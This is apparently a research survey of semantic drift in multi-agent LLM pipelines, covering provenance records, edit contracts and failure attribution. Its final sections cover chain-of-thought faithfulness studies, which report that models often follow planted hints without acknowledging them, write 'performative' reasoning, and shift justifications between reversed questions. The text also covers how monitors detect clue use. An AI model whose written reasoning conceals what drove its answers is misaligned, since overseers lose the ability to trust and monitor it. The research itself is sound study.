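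### Semantic register compression

The instruments above compare one text with another, while Fernandez (2026), in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, measured how a whole collection of texts changes. Fernandez suspected that varied texts become more alike when an agent rewrites them in one register, meaning a style of language suited to a purpose, such as a neutral report or a critique.

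The system had three agents. A collector wrote a neutral report on a political claim, an evaluator turned the report into an assessment, and a decider read only the assessment and rated the claim's truth on a six-point scale from "pants-fire" to "true". The 50 claims included ten from each rating except "true". With GPT-4.1-mini, the decider rated 48% of them half-true, 42% barely-true, and none mostly-true or true. A single agent spread its ratings more widely.

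To find where the differences disappeared, Fernandez computed an embedding for every text at every stage. The texts at stage t whose claims share a rating have an average embedding, or centroid, c. With K ratings, the separation at stage t is the average distance between centroids:

Sₜ = 2/(K(K − 1)) × Σ ‖cₜ,ᵢ − cₜ,ⱼ‖, summed over all pairs i < j

Compression is the percentage lost since the input:

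Cₜ = 100 × (S_input − Sₜ) / S_input

The collector barely changed the separation, from 0.1480 for the input to 0.1484. The evaluator reduced it to 0.1328. Fernandez then used the same evaluator prompt on film reviews and on synthetic records of emergency patients.

| Task | Separation of inputs | After the evaluator | Compression | Compression in the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.1480 | 0.1328 | 10.3% | 41.7% |
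| Sentiment of film reviews | 0.2077 | 0.1491 | 28.2% | 27.2% |
| Medical triage | 0.4433 | 0.4029 | 9.1% | 20.0% |

Fernandez also gave the evaluator different instructions on a new sample of claims, whose input separation was 0.1415.

| Evaluator's task | Separation | Most common final ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise the claim | 0.1180 | Barely-true, half-true |
| Weigh both sides | 0.1015 | Half-true |
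| Give a score from 1 to 10 | 0.1110 | Pants-fire |
| Look for signs of credibility | 0.2052 | Mostly-true, true |
| Pass the report on unchanged | 0.1418 | False |

Looking for credibility raised the separation by 45% but barely improved the decider's accuracy. The decider mostly chose the top two ratings, although only a fifth of the claims were mostly-true and none were true. The assessments also cannot have contained more information about the ratings than the reports they came from, by the data-processing inequality. Separation therefore measures how far apart groups of texts lie, which can increase while the meaning gets worse.

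### How an instrument can create an effect

The last column of the first table comes from the study's revision note. In the first version, Fernandez used Italian prompts with the English fact-checking and triage texts. According to the note, this inflated the separation at the input stage, so later stages appeared to lose more. Correcting the language removed three-quarters of the fact-checking effect and more than half of the triage effect. The sentiment test had used English prompts from the start, and its result barely changed.

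Sample size probably distorts the figures too. Even if the ratings made no difference to the texts, the centroids of two groups of n texts would differ slightly by chance, typically by about σ√(2/n), where σ is the spread of the embeddings. Moving from 10 texts per rating to 100 would therefore shrink this chance distance by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

The measured separation shrinks by almost that much. In a test with 10 political claims per rating, the separation was about 0.43 when the evaluator changed little, compared with about 0.14 in the tests with 100 per rating. Most of the separation may therefore be due to chance rather than the ratings. Fernandez suggests that triage has a high separation because its categories are clearly distinct, but that test also had only 10 texts per category. The sentiment test also had 10 per category but a much lower separation, so the spread of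 the texts must matter as well as their number.

If chance produces most of the separation, an evaluator that writes every assessment in the same style will reduce that separation by making all the texts more alike. Fernandez acknowledges that the study did not control for style, length or shared words. Randomly shuffling the ratings and repeating the calculation would show how much of the separation depends on the ratings. The crowding of the final ratings is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on embeddings and persisted with 500 claims, 91% of which ended up rated half-true or barely-true.

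Frias nearly published a false effect of this kind. In all 180 comparisons, reversing an instruction moved its embedding less than restating it did, which suggested that embeddings don't capture reversal. But the reversals kept most of the original words, while the restatements kept almost none. With word overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons.

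### Scores for a whole conversation

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* proposes an Intent Drift Score to measure intent drift, a dialogue's gradual departure from what the user wants. The score combines semantic, structural and temporal signals over the whole conversation. It is meant to run during the dialogue, and its running time grows in proportion to the dialogue's length. Its correlation with human ratings was above 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and it detected drift earlier than measures of shared wording did.

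The score is "prefix-monotone", which presumably means it can rise or stay level as the conversation continues but never fall. That suits an alarm, because a problem that raises the score at turn 5 will still show at turn 20. But if the model misunderstands a request and then corrects itself, the score stays as high as it was before the correction.

Other measures can fall after they rise. *Drift No More?* (2025) compared a model with a reference model at each turn, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence tended to level off instead of growing without limit. Whether drift seems to accumulate therefore depends partly on whether a score adds up past departures or measures only the current one. *SPASM* (2026), which tests whether a simulated character stays consistent, reports both kinds of score. It repeats the same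 questions at intervals and measures the embedding distance between each answer and the first one, then also reports the area under the resulting curve.

A conversation-level score also has to allow for users who change their minds. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) found that agents scored 0.734 on tasks when the user stated the final request at the start and only confirmed it afterwards, but 0.469 when the user's intent changed over the same number of turns. A score that always compared the conversation with the first request would make this drop harder to interpret, because it would penalise agents for following the user's new wishes.

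### Three comparisons

The earlier example of a miscopied dose showed that the result depends on which texts an evaluator compares. In the table, a second stage repeats the error, then a third looks up the leaflet and restores the correct 15 mg.

| Text | Dose | Compared with its predecessor | Compared with the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 50 mg | Changed | Changed |
| Second stage | 50 mg | Same | Changed |
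| Third stage (final output) | 15 mg | Changed | Same |

In a three-stage process, the first stage might introduce an error, the second copy it, and the third correct it. Comparing each stage's output with its input shows where the meaning changed. This identifies the faulty first stage, but it also flags the third for making a correction. Comparing each output with the original source shows which texts were wrong and how long the error lasted, but it flags the second stage for an error it only copied. It also counts permitted changes repeatedly, because a detail that an early summary rightly left out is missing from every later text.

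Comparing only the final output with the source shows whether the result is right, which is what the user mainly wants to know. In this example, it would show no error and wouldn't reveal that one stage can't copy a dose reliably. The document-editing test has a similar limit. Laban and colleagues score a document after an edit and its reversal, so they can't tell which of the two caused an error, and a poor edit that is easy to reverse still scores well.

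The choice matters more when changes are small. "Approval is required" might become "expected", then "recommended", then "optional". Each step could pass a check that compares neighbouring stages, yet the last version removes the rule. Entailment is safer than similarity here because if the first text entails the second and the second entails the third, the first also entails the third. A chain that passes a perfect entailment check at every handoff can lose content but can't add a claim that the source doesn't support. But a real check that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, is right at all of ten handoffs only about 60% of the time, so a direct comparison with the source is still worth making.

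## What to record at each handoff

These comparisons are possible only if someone has kept the texts. A useful record of a handoff includes the exact text the stage received, the exact text it produced, and the stage's instructions, which determine what it was allowed to change. It should also include the text that reached the next stage, because software may shorten or reformat a message on the way.

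### Saved copies

The simplest option is to save all of this in full. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the inputs matter. It asked language models to find the step that made each failure unavoidable in TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. A model that read the complete trace at once found the right step in 28% of cases, compared with 18% without the inputs and 16% with only the agents' outputs. An output can show that an agent did not act on a warning, but not whether the agent received it.

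Logs designed for ordinary software monitoring often contain even less. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) built traces in which one stage picks a valid reference to the wrong record and later stages correctly update that wrong record. Given the full trace, five models identified the stage that made the wrong choice in 34–97% of cases, depending on the model. Given cut-down logs, including two based on common monitoring standards, they detected nearly every failure but identified that stage in at most 0.5% of cases.

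Zhu and Pu also removed one kind of information at a time. When they removed the content of the decision, which is the reference the stage had picked, no model found a single origin. The traces came in pairs that looked identical without this content, so even a perfect reader could expect to get only half of them right. Removing the table that showed which record each reference pointed to lowered accuracy by 19 to 80 percentage points. But removing tool inputs and state changes left four of the five models at least as accurate as before, so recording more does not always help whoever reads the trace.

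Full inputs take far more space than outputs, because each call may receive the whole conversation again. If 20 calls each write 1,000 tokens and read everything written before them, the outputs total 20,000 tokens and the inputs 190,000. Software can avoid storing most of this repetition by saving each text once and recording which calls received it. Compressing the trace also saves space, but *CoLFA* (2026) notes that compression and filtering may remove details that an investigator needs later.

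### Structured fields and protected text

A stage can also pass on named fields, such as "approval: missing" and "action: stop", instead of prose. A program can compare these values exactly. Sun and colleagues' experiment showed that a single such label can determine whether the next agent stops.

Fields record nuance poorly. Suppose a manager calls a discount "probably acceptable if X and Y", and the form offers only "approved" and "not approved". Either value loses the conditions, and the result looks more official than the sentence it replaced. A designer can add the value "conditional" and a field for the manager's exact words, but can't foresee every qualification, so most handoffs will still need some prose.

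A protected list holds instructions and facts that must arrive word for word. Ordinary software attaches the list to each handoff, so no model can reword it. Wang and colleagues' list of standing instructions worked this way, but a model chose which instructions to include and missed a few. A protected sentence can also go out of date when the user changes their mind, or become unclear out of context, like "don't send it yet".

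### Provenance records

A provenance record is structured data that travels with a claim and lists its source, evidence, support status and history. Cao and Dou tested whether such records keep claims from changing. They used claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted. The test had five stages, each a separate model call with no memory of the others.

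Some chains used the same model at every stage, and Cao and Dou averaged the results of these chains across five small open-weight models. A mixed chain used Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite, always in that order. In the text-only version, each call received only the previous call's text. In the other version, each call received the claim with its provenance record and had to return both as JSON, a text format with named fields.

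An entailment model compared every output with the original claim, and a program assigned one of the five relations introduced earlier by applying these rules in order:

- **Contradicted:** the probability that the output contradicts the original is at least 0.65.
- **Equivalent:** the probability of entailment is at least 0.30 in both directions.
- **Expanded:** only the entailment from output to original reaches 0.30.
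- **Contracted:** only the entailment from original to output reaches 0.30.
- **Lost:** neither direction reaches 0.30.

Cao and Dou chose the thresholds that worked best on 145 outputs, which a language model had labelled and a person had corrected. They don't report how accurate the best thresholds were. The 0.30 threshold is lenient, since two texts can count as equivalent even when the estimated probability of entailment is below 50%.

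In the text-only chains with one model, 74.7% of claims were equivalent to the original after the first stage and 62.7% after the fifth. In the mixed chain, this share fell from 93.5% to 31.3%. With provenance records, this share stayed above 96% at every stage of the one-model chains and ended at 95.7% in the mixed chain. The table gives the results after the fifth stage.

| | One model, text only | One model, with records | Five models, text only | Five models, with records |
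|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Expanded | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Contracted | 3.9% | below 0.1% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Contradicted | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Lost | 7.4% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.104 | 0.006 | 0.194 | 0.007 |
| Unsupported share of the output's facts | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |

More than half of the mixed chain's loss came at the fourth stage, Mistral's, where the share of equivalent claims fell from 79.3% to 41.6%. Because the order of the models never varied, the cause could be Mistral itself, its position or the texts it received, so the result doesn't show that mixing models causes drift.

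The mean embedding distance is a weak indicator of changed meaning. It was only 0.104 in the one-model chains, although 37.3% of the claims had changed. Even if every claim that kept its meaning had a distance of zero, the changed claims would average just 0.28, which is below the 0.4 alarm threshold of the drift guard that Frias audited.

Much of the improvement probably comes from copying the claim unchanged. In the first three stages of the mixed chain with records, every output was equivalent and the mean embedding distance was 0.000. Paraphrasing nearly always moves an embedding at least slightly, so Qwen, Gemma and Llama apparently returned almost every claim word for word. Both versions called for a summary, but the one with records gave the model a form with the claim already filled in. The form alone might explain much of the gain. Cao and Dou did not test the parts of the record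 separately. An obvious control would be the same JSON form with only the claim in it.

Copying is right when a claim should arrive unchanged, but ordinary software can do that without a model. The experiment also provides little evidence about stages that have to condense or combine claims and so can't copy them.

The models preserved the records less well than the claims. An output passed only if it was valid JSON and reproduced the support status, source, evidence and history. In the one-model chains, 84–94% of outputs passed at each stage. In the mixed chain, 64.6% of Mistral's outputs passed, followed by 99.9% of Granite's. Granite's pass rate is misleading because the check compared each output with the record that stage received, so Granite could pass by copying a damaged record. It would be safer for software to keep the record and give each model only an identifier for it.

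A record can show the final reader that nobody found support for a claim. A chain that passes along only text loses that information, even when it preserves the claim perfectly.

### Records of each edit

*Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) presents Reactant, a tool for documents that agents revise repeatedly, which ties every change to a request. The writer puts requests in the document, beside the passages they concern, and can mark text that must not change. An agent carries out one request at a time. For each request, Reactant saves the request, the document before and after, and the agent's list of what it added, deleted or replaced.

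In one example, proofreading turns "We recieved report from the the editor yesterday" into "We received the report from the editor yesterday". The list of changes has three entries: a corrected spelling, an added "the" and a deleted "the". A program checks that the entries turn the first version exactly into the second. It doesn't check meaning, so changing "may cause" to "causes" would pass as long as the agent listed it. But a reader would see that change next to the request to proofread and could tell that nobody had asked for it.

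One of Xiao's colleagues used the history this way on a paper written with a student, and traced a puzzling passage to an instruction so vague that the agent had also changed another file. Three colleagues used Reactant for more than four months, but Xiao did not compare it with other tools.

*REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sets limits before an edit is made. A model turns the user's request into a contract that specifies which files an agent may change, how many lines it may change and which text must stay exactly as it is. For a request to change a paper's title, the contract allows two changed lines and protects the author's name and the section labels. A program then rejects any edit that breaks the contract.

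The researchers planted faults, such as a deleted citation, between the edit and the save. They compared contracts with other ways of editing, including Git, the standard program for merging versions of files.

| Method | Successful edits | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Agent rewrites the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Agent changes selected text, no contract | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Git merge, no contract | 53 of 180 | 123 |
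| Contract | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git reported no conflict in any of the 176 merges it attempted, because it checks whether changes overlap, not whether anyone authorised them. The contracts scored perfectly, but the test favoured them because the planted faults broke the kinds of rule that contracts contain. An agent allowed to change two lines could still turn "must" into "may" within them. Contracts can also be too strict. In a smaller test, edits succeeded in 44 of 48 cases under the researchers' handwritten contracts, compared with 46 of 48 under the models' contracts.

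### Following a small change through a pipeline

Saved texts show what happened in one run, but not how sensitive the system is to a different wording. In *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026), the method is to compare two runs that differ at one stage and follow the difference through the later stages. The sensitivity of a link between two stages is

σ = average of (difference in the later output ÷ difference in the earlier output)

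The link amplifies differences if σ is above 1 and reduces them if σ is below 1. How we measure difference depends on the data. The difference between two categories is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For sets of documents, the difference is greater the less they overlap, and for prose it is the embedding distance.

One system tested was a company's conversational assistant, which rewrites the user's query, retrieves documents, plans the next step and composes a reply. The three links between these stages had sensitivities of 1.128, 0.295 and 1.069. Their product predicts that about 36% of a difference in the rewritten query will reach the reply, and the measured figure was 37%.

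The averages combine two kinds of behaviour. In most pairs of runs, retrieval reduced the difference, with a median ratio of 0.65. In a minority, changing a single word of the query made retrieval return different documents, and the difference grew.

A small difference can also change which steps a system takes. When Nilayam and Nayak swapped the prompt of the rewriting stage, 37.5% of runs took different steps afterwards. In borderline cases, the difference was 0.225 after rewriting, 0.367 after retrieval and only about 0.01 after planning. Yet one category in the plan had changed, and that category determined what the system did next. The 0.01 is puzzling, because one changed category among five or six equally weighted fields should contribute almost 0.2. Either figure could fall below an alarm threshold, but an exact comparison of that field would catch the change.

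QUIVER measures influence, not correctness. If a user changes "refund the order" to "do not refund the order", the reply should change too, and a link that produces the same output for both has lost the instruction. Testers therefore need changes whose correct effect is known, such as a paraphrase that should leave the outcome the same and a reversal that should change it. The prompts swapped in this experiment mostly changed the query substantially, so there is little evidence about small changes.

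### Whether a message still affects the reply

An agent can write fluent, relevant text that takes no account of what it has just received. Suppose a drafting agent revises a report after each round of comments. Every draft might match the brief and score well for meaning even if the agent ignores the comments. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose a measure of this dependence. With S for the previous draft, A for the comments and S′ for the next draft, the contribution of the comments is

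ε = I(A; S′ | S) / H(S′ | S)

The denominator is the uncertainty, in bits, about the next draft when the previous one is known. The numerator is how much of that uncertainty the comments remove. The ratio is 0 if the comments don't help predict the next draft and 1 if they remove all the uncertainty. The calculation first sorts messages into a limited number of types because whole texts rarely repeat.

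The measure requires no correct answers or examples of healthy behaviour, but unlike scores based on meaning, it could give a high score to an agent that always did the opposite of what the comments asked. It also requires a long record. Of 58 conversations between a person and a model, only 25 gave a usable reading for the model's messages. Replacing messages with ones from other turns removed 87–92% of the measured contribution, so the measure is sensitive to which message precedes which reply.

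Hafez and colleagues also define "closure", which holds when the next stage receives exactly what the previous one sent, after any intended step such as compaction. Their logs contained only one copy of each message, so closure held automatically and they could not test whether the measure detects a lost or altered message. Testing this requires one copy from each side of the handoff. They also had no known cases of drift, so they report no false-alarm rate or detection delay.

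### Finding the stage at fault

When a run fails, a developer wants to know which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark for identifying both, and defines the decisive mistake as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. The benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 systems, 126 of them assembled by an algorithm. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures and were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

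With GPT-4o, the best method for finding the right agent read the whole log at once and was correct in 53.5% of cases. The best method for finding the right step went through the log step by step and was correct in 14.2% of cases, while guessing a step at random would have averaged 11.6%. Later results are much better.

| Data | Method | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, average of both parts | Best 2025 methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
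| Who&When, generated systems | Claude Opus 5, plain log | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| Who&When, generated systems | Claude Opus 5, graph | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | Claude Opus 5, plain log | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | Claude Opus 5, graph | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| TraceElephant | Agent searching the full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | The same, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

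The Opus results come from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026). Its graph records which steps reused earlier work, and a model follows these links back from the failure, checking each against the log. The graph helps, but the newer model accounts for most of the progress, since GPT-4o found only 13.5% of the steps when it read the generated systems' logs in one go.

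High scores can also come from how people label the data. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that blaming the last step for every failure matched the labels 67–96% of the time on its customer-service runs. Most of those agents had given up, and by convention the label for giving up is placed near the end of the run. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures.

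Planted errors give more reliable labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs, each of which succeeded until someone inserted one error. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) identifies surface cues in that benchmark, so a model may find an error partly by recognising signs that it was inserted.

The benchmarks also define the stage at fault differently. Suppose one stage copies a dose of 15 mg as 50 mg, and a later dose-checking stage misses the error. Who&When's definition identifies the copying stage, while TraceElephant's identifies the checking stage because the run could still have recovered until then. Someone investigating semantic drift needs to find the copying stage. If an error persists once it appears, they can find that stage among 1,000 in about ten comparisons by checking the middle text and repeatedly halving the range.

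### Delay and false alarms

Saving a text hardly slows a system down, but a check that can block a handoff has to finish before the next stage starts. Reactant handles only one edit at a time in each project. In the main test of RevGuard, writing and reviewing contracts accounted for 13% of the model costs. Investigating a failure takes more tokens when the model reads the log in small pieces. On Who&When's hand-built system, reading a log all at once took about 17,000 tokens, compared with 88,000 step by step.

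False alarms are a bigger problem when drift is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 handoffs contain drift, and a monitor catches 9 of them but flags a tenth of the 990 good ones. It raises 108 alarms, of which 99 are false. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such monitors to decide which runs people review first.

A model can also blame a stage without enough evidence. Zhu and Pu gave models traces that fitted two possible origins equally well and told them to withhold an answer in such cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases. When told to rule out the alternatives first, it named a single origin in only 38.9%, but it also withheld slightly more answers that the trace supported.

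## Whether written reasoning reports what produced the answer

Saved texts can show that a stage received "suggest which emails to delete" and produced "delete these emails", but not how the model got from one to the other. The model's chain of thought explains this only if it is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with three other properties. Reasoning is correct if its statements are true and its steps are valid, plausible if it convinces a reader, and monitorable if someone can use it to tell what the system is doing.

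Suppose someone asks a model whether 91 is a prime number. The model may settle on "no" at once because 7 × 13 = 91 is common in its training data, and then write that 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 but is divisible by 7. This reasoning is correct and plausible, but it did not produce the answer.

Suppose a model has to count the days from 28 February to 3 March in a leap year and writes "28, 29, 1, 2, 3, five? no, don't count the 28th, four". This is hard to follow, but if the model got its answer from that count, the text is faithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a suggestion by Levy and colleagues that a chain of thought may be an "externalized computational state", more like working notes than a message to a reader. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a trace may reflect what the model relied on and still be incorrect.

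Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning written after the conclusion can still be faithful. If a model answers 7 × 13 from memory and then writes "I recall that 7 × 13 is 91", the sentence comes too late to influence the answer but still reports its cause.

Researchers often treat a readable explanation as a faithful one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Is Not Explainability*, estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Researchers cannot look up what produced an answer, so they test faithfulness by changing something in the prompt or the reasoning and observing the result.

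### Planting a hint

In the most common test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favours a different option, such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint presumably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). A critical essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that they compared similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the answers but did not appear in the reasoning.

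*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to models trained to reason at length. It used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a leaked piece of grading code. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that paper's main results and repeats the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared two models on a smaller scale, using graduate-level science questions.

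| Study | Model | Switches that the reasoning acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Benton and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen, Benton and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 54.3% |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 89.4% |

The unfaithful chains of thought in the 2025 study were longer than the faithful ones, so the models did not omit the hints for lack of space. The percentages depend heavily on the judging method. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 switches, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

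A Redwood Research project found the same problem when it reran the test on thirty models. According to its write-up, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints far less often than the 2025 study had reported, and its reasoning seemed far more faithful. The choice of judge model may explain part of the difference in faithfulness. With Claude 3 Opus, a model from the period of the original study, as judge, the figure was close to the published one, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts as much more faithful. Determining which judge was right would require independent labels.

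All ten Claude models in the rerun still followed some of the hints, though the newer ones did so less often. This corrects an earlier claim in Anthropic's model documentation that these tests no longer worked because recent models had largely stopped using the hints.

Models in the rerun acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap comes from the test, which counts a correct hint only on questions the model first got wrong. The model may solve such a question on a second attempt without using the hint. When the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes solved without help, the median gap fell to 19 points.

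### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Another kind of test changes the chain of thought and checks whether the answer changes too. Lanham and colleagues ran this test on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one version, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. In another, they added a mistake to one sentence and had the model continue from there.

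In one question, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in that reasoning, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and picked 4.67%. It had evidently used the reasoning, since changing one figure there changed the answer.

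On that set of algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of science questions. Without reasoning, the model correctly answered 82–96% of the questions in each science set, but only 28% of the algebra problems. However, answers can depend on reasoning without becoming much more accurate. On a set of logic problems, reasoning barely improved accuracy, yet the model's answers depended on it more than in any other set except algebra.

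Two further tests changed the written reasoning to see why it helped. Replacing it with rows of dots made the model no more accurate than it was with no reasoning, so extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the model was probably not relying on a code hidden in the exact phrasing. These results come from a 2023 model. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* later questioned whether Lanham and colleagues' measure of how much answers depend on the written reasoning tracks faithfulness at all.

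In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues used a similar method to look for answers that a model had settled on early. They stopped the reasoning at successive points and forced the model to answer. A second model read the same partial text and named the answer, if any, that the text had indicated so far. The table shows the difference between how fast the forced answers and the second model's answers became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means both improved at the same pace.

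| Model | General exam questions | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.334 | 0.185 |

On the easier exam questions, the models could often give their final answer long before it appeared in their written reasoning, a pattern Boppana and colleagues call "performative" reasoning. On the harder questions, DeepSeek-R1's text showed its answers about as soon as the model could give them. The word "performative" may be too strong for some cases, because a model whose early answer never changes could have been checking its work and found no mistake. Planting a mistake during the checking could show whether the model was really checking.

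Jia and colleagues combine these ideas in three requirements. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they are:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low, so someone who has read the reasoning can predict the answer.
- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, so for someone who has read the reasoning, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing C changes A.

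The data-processing inequality holds, with the reasoning as the middle text, when the reasoning is complete. If a hint changes the answer without changing the reasoning, some information has passed directly from the prompt (P) to the answer (A). The divisions of 91 are sufficient for the answer but not necessary, because the model would have given the same answer without them.

A model can do better than another on one requirement and worse on a different one. Jia and colleagues tested two models. Qwen3-8B acknowledged hints far more often than the other model, but hiding its reasoning changed its answers less. They conclude that this change in answers is a biased measure of whether the reasoning is necessary, and their other measures did rank the models as expected. Another possible explanation is that Qwen3-8B mentioned the hints in reasoning that its answers didn't depend on.

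### Asking the question in reverse

Planted hints and altered reasoning are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead used ordinary questions in reversed pairs, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?" Exactly one question in each pair should get a yes.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no, and its written reasoning was that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. It also answered no to the reversed question, but its reasoning was that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts at the first question and 126 of 200 at the second.

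A reader who saw only one of the justifications might accept it, but comparing the two shows that the meaning of "south of" changed between the questions. The new meaning is explicit in the second chain of thought, but nothing there shows that the model had used a different one for the same places.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, collecting ten answers to each question. They called a pair unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed a general bias towards yes or no for that type of question.

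| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

The last figure represents two pairs. It isn't directly comparable with the hint test, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the hint in 75% of cases, because the percentages have different bases. The hint test's percentage is based only on cases in which something had influenced the answer, while the percentage for the reversed questions is based on every pair, including the great majority in which no bias showed.

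Reversing a question may also lead the model to draw on different facts, so it could be reasoning honestly each time. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this possible but think it less likely, partly because models often kept the same facts for one version and altered them for the other. The model's activations also partly revealed the bias before the reasoning began.

### Hints that need no reasoning

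The main objection to hint tests is that a model can use a hint such as "the answer is (A)" without thinking about it, so it has no need to write anything down. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) supports this objection with an experiment showing that three of the hints from Anthropic's earlier tests were so simple that the models could extract the answer at least 99% of the time without any reasoning.

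METR also found a flaw in how one such test identified hint use. The test counted a model as having used the hint if it answered wrongly without one and correctly with one. But when METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice without hints, it correctly answered 16 of the 52 questions it had first got wrong, so the test could mistake a correct guess for unreported use of a hint.

METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty for its own test. One is an email about a donkey that eats 3 inches of pasta and leaves 8, with an instruction to add 4 to the original length, which gives 15. METR paired the clues with mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that the model had failed to solve in ten attempts, so guessing was impractical. Across 21,272 runs with clues too hard to use without reasoning, METR found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the working nor acknowledged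 the clue.

That result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness, which accepts reasoning that shows every major step even if it gives a false reason for the steps. In METR's illustration, a model uses the clue "7 + 8 * 2" but writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning includes every step but would mislead someone trying to trace where the 23 came from. Under the stricter definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues.

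METR asked whether a model's written reasoning contains enough information for developers to monitor it. Another model, which saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. Detection was easier than it would be in ordinary use because METR had pressed the models to use the clues, and because the runs with clues involved problems the models couldn't solve, while the others involved problems they could.

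Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, raise a different objection, that an explanation can be faithful but incomplete. With three small models, the hint test classified at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. But in many settings, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in over 20% of those cases, so the reasoning had affected it. Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, a model might look for arguments in favour of the hinted option and then rely on them.

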